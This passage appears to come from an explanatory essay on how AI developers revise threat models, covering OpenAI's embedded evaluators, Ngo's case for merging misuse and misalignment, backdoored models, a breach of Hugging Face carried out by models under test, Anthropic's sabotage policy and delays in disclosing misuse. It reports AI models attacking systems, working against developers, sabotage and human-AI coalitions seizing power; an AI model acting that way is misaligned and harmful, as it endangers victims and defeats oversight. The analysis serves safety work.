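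The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI divided the team's work by subject a few weeks after the breach, with separate owners for biology and cyber. Specialists may notice changes in their own fields sooner, but the split may make later revisions to the threat model harder. A new harm that belongs to neither field might have no owner, and deciding whether an existing scenario covers it requires someone who knows all the scenarios.

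OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to check part of the company's work. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, so they will reveal little about whether OpenAI is considering the right scenarios for misuse by malicious customers.

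### Is misuse really different from misalignment?

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed that people stop separating misuse from misalignment. He expected people to misuse AI agents by giving them a bad goal and leaving them to pursue it. An agent would then act much like one that had chosen the goal itself.

Ngo also argued that the two problems need similar technical work. Monitoring users requires much of the same equipment as monitoring AI systems. Someone might hide a backdoor in a model, so that a certain input makes it behave very differently. Finding that backdoor is similar to finding a model that might turn against its developer on its own.

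The Hugging Face breach supports much of this argument. Hugging Face would have faced the same intrusion if a criminal had stolen access to the same models and ordered the same attack. Better isolation, faster alerts and a way to stop the models would have helped in both cases. OpenAI's monitor looks for data theft regardless of who chose the goal. OpenAI had also reduced the models' refusals for the test, and developers usually think of refusals as a defence against malicious users.

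However, the cases would need different remedies afterwards. OpenAI could close a criminal's account and look for other stolen logins. Because there was no criminal, it instead had to change how it trained and tested its models. For example, it is improving the systems that score a model's behaviour in training, so that they discourage unsafe actions more reliably. That would do little to prevent an operation like the Iranian one, in which ChatGPT did what its users wanted. A model that was better at inferring its users' intentions could help a propagandist even more, unless another rule prevented this.

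Ngo's proposed replacement is to plan for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. He says it usually doesn't matter whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge. This idea fits an AI-enabled coup well, but it fits poorly with agents that were trying to do well on a benchmark and weren't obviously seeking power, and with the ordinary fraudsters who account for much of misuse.

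He is more convincing on governance, where he argues that who the attacker is can matter more than whether a harm counts as misuse or misalignment. Terrorists might depend on an open-weight model to make a biological weapon, but a state would have good AI anyway, and open models might help other people defend themselves against it. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's weapons threshold, because safeguards on Claude can do more to stop a team that has no comparable model than a state that can build one. That would be a good reason to stop using state programmes as the main example, though Anthropic doesn't give it.

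One row of Anthropic's policy already covers both misuse and misalignment. It applies to AI systems that could carry out sabotage if directed towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently", which can include cases where a person orders the sabotage. Anthropic called the row "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in April 2026 and had renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by July. The new name suggests a narrower subject, but Anthropic kept the wording about deliberate direction.

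Other developers could do the same for cyberattacks. A single scenario could describe the break-in and the defences that would contain it. It would need separate branches for a criminal, an employee and a model acting on its own, because different measures prevent each kind of attack.

### What developers don't see

Developers can revise their threat models only in response to misuse they know about. In the Latin American case, much of the evidence came from internal reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT. If they had written those reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have known much less. The reports weren't fully reliable, since the operators had asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of their claims.

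The number of cases is also hard to interpret. If a company exposes 20 campaigns one year and 40 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. Careful attackers are probably under-represented, so a threat model based on these cases will tend to describe attackers who make mistakes.

Developers of open-weight models have far less evidence of misuse, because they receive no record of what people do with private copies. They have to rely on reports from victims, security firms and other outsiders. In November 2025, for example, Google's threat intelligence group described malware that Russian military hackers had used in Ukraine. The malware prompted Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for stealing files. It sent these requests through Hugging Face's service, so investigators could at least find them in the malware.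 If the hackers had run Qwen on their own computers to plan the attack, they might have left no trace of using it.

A fall in misuse of hosted models could mean that attackers have moved to open ones. A developer that sees its own cases decline would need outside evidence before it could safely relax a safeguard.

Publication adds a delay. The table shows the time between the earliest activity that the company reported and its public account.

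| Case | Earliest reported activity | Public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions with Claude Code by a suspected Chinese state group | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | About 2 months |
| Extraction of OpenAI models' hidden reasoning | First week of July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | About 12 weeks |
| Iranian articles under false names | July 2025 | 8 October 2026 | About 15 months |

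Some of the delay comes from the time it takes to notice the misuse and investigate it. A company may also have good reason to fix a weakness before describing it in public. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach much faster, about a week after the victim announced the attack.

A delay in disclosing a new misuse method does much of its harm to other developers. Until they learn of the new method, they may keep testing their models against the old one, and a developer that releases open weights in that time can't add the missing safeguard later.
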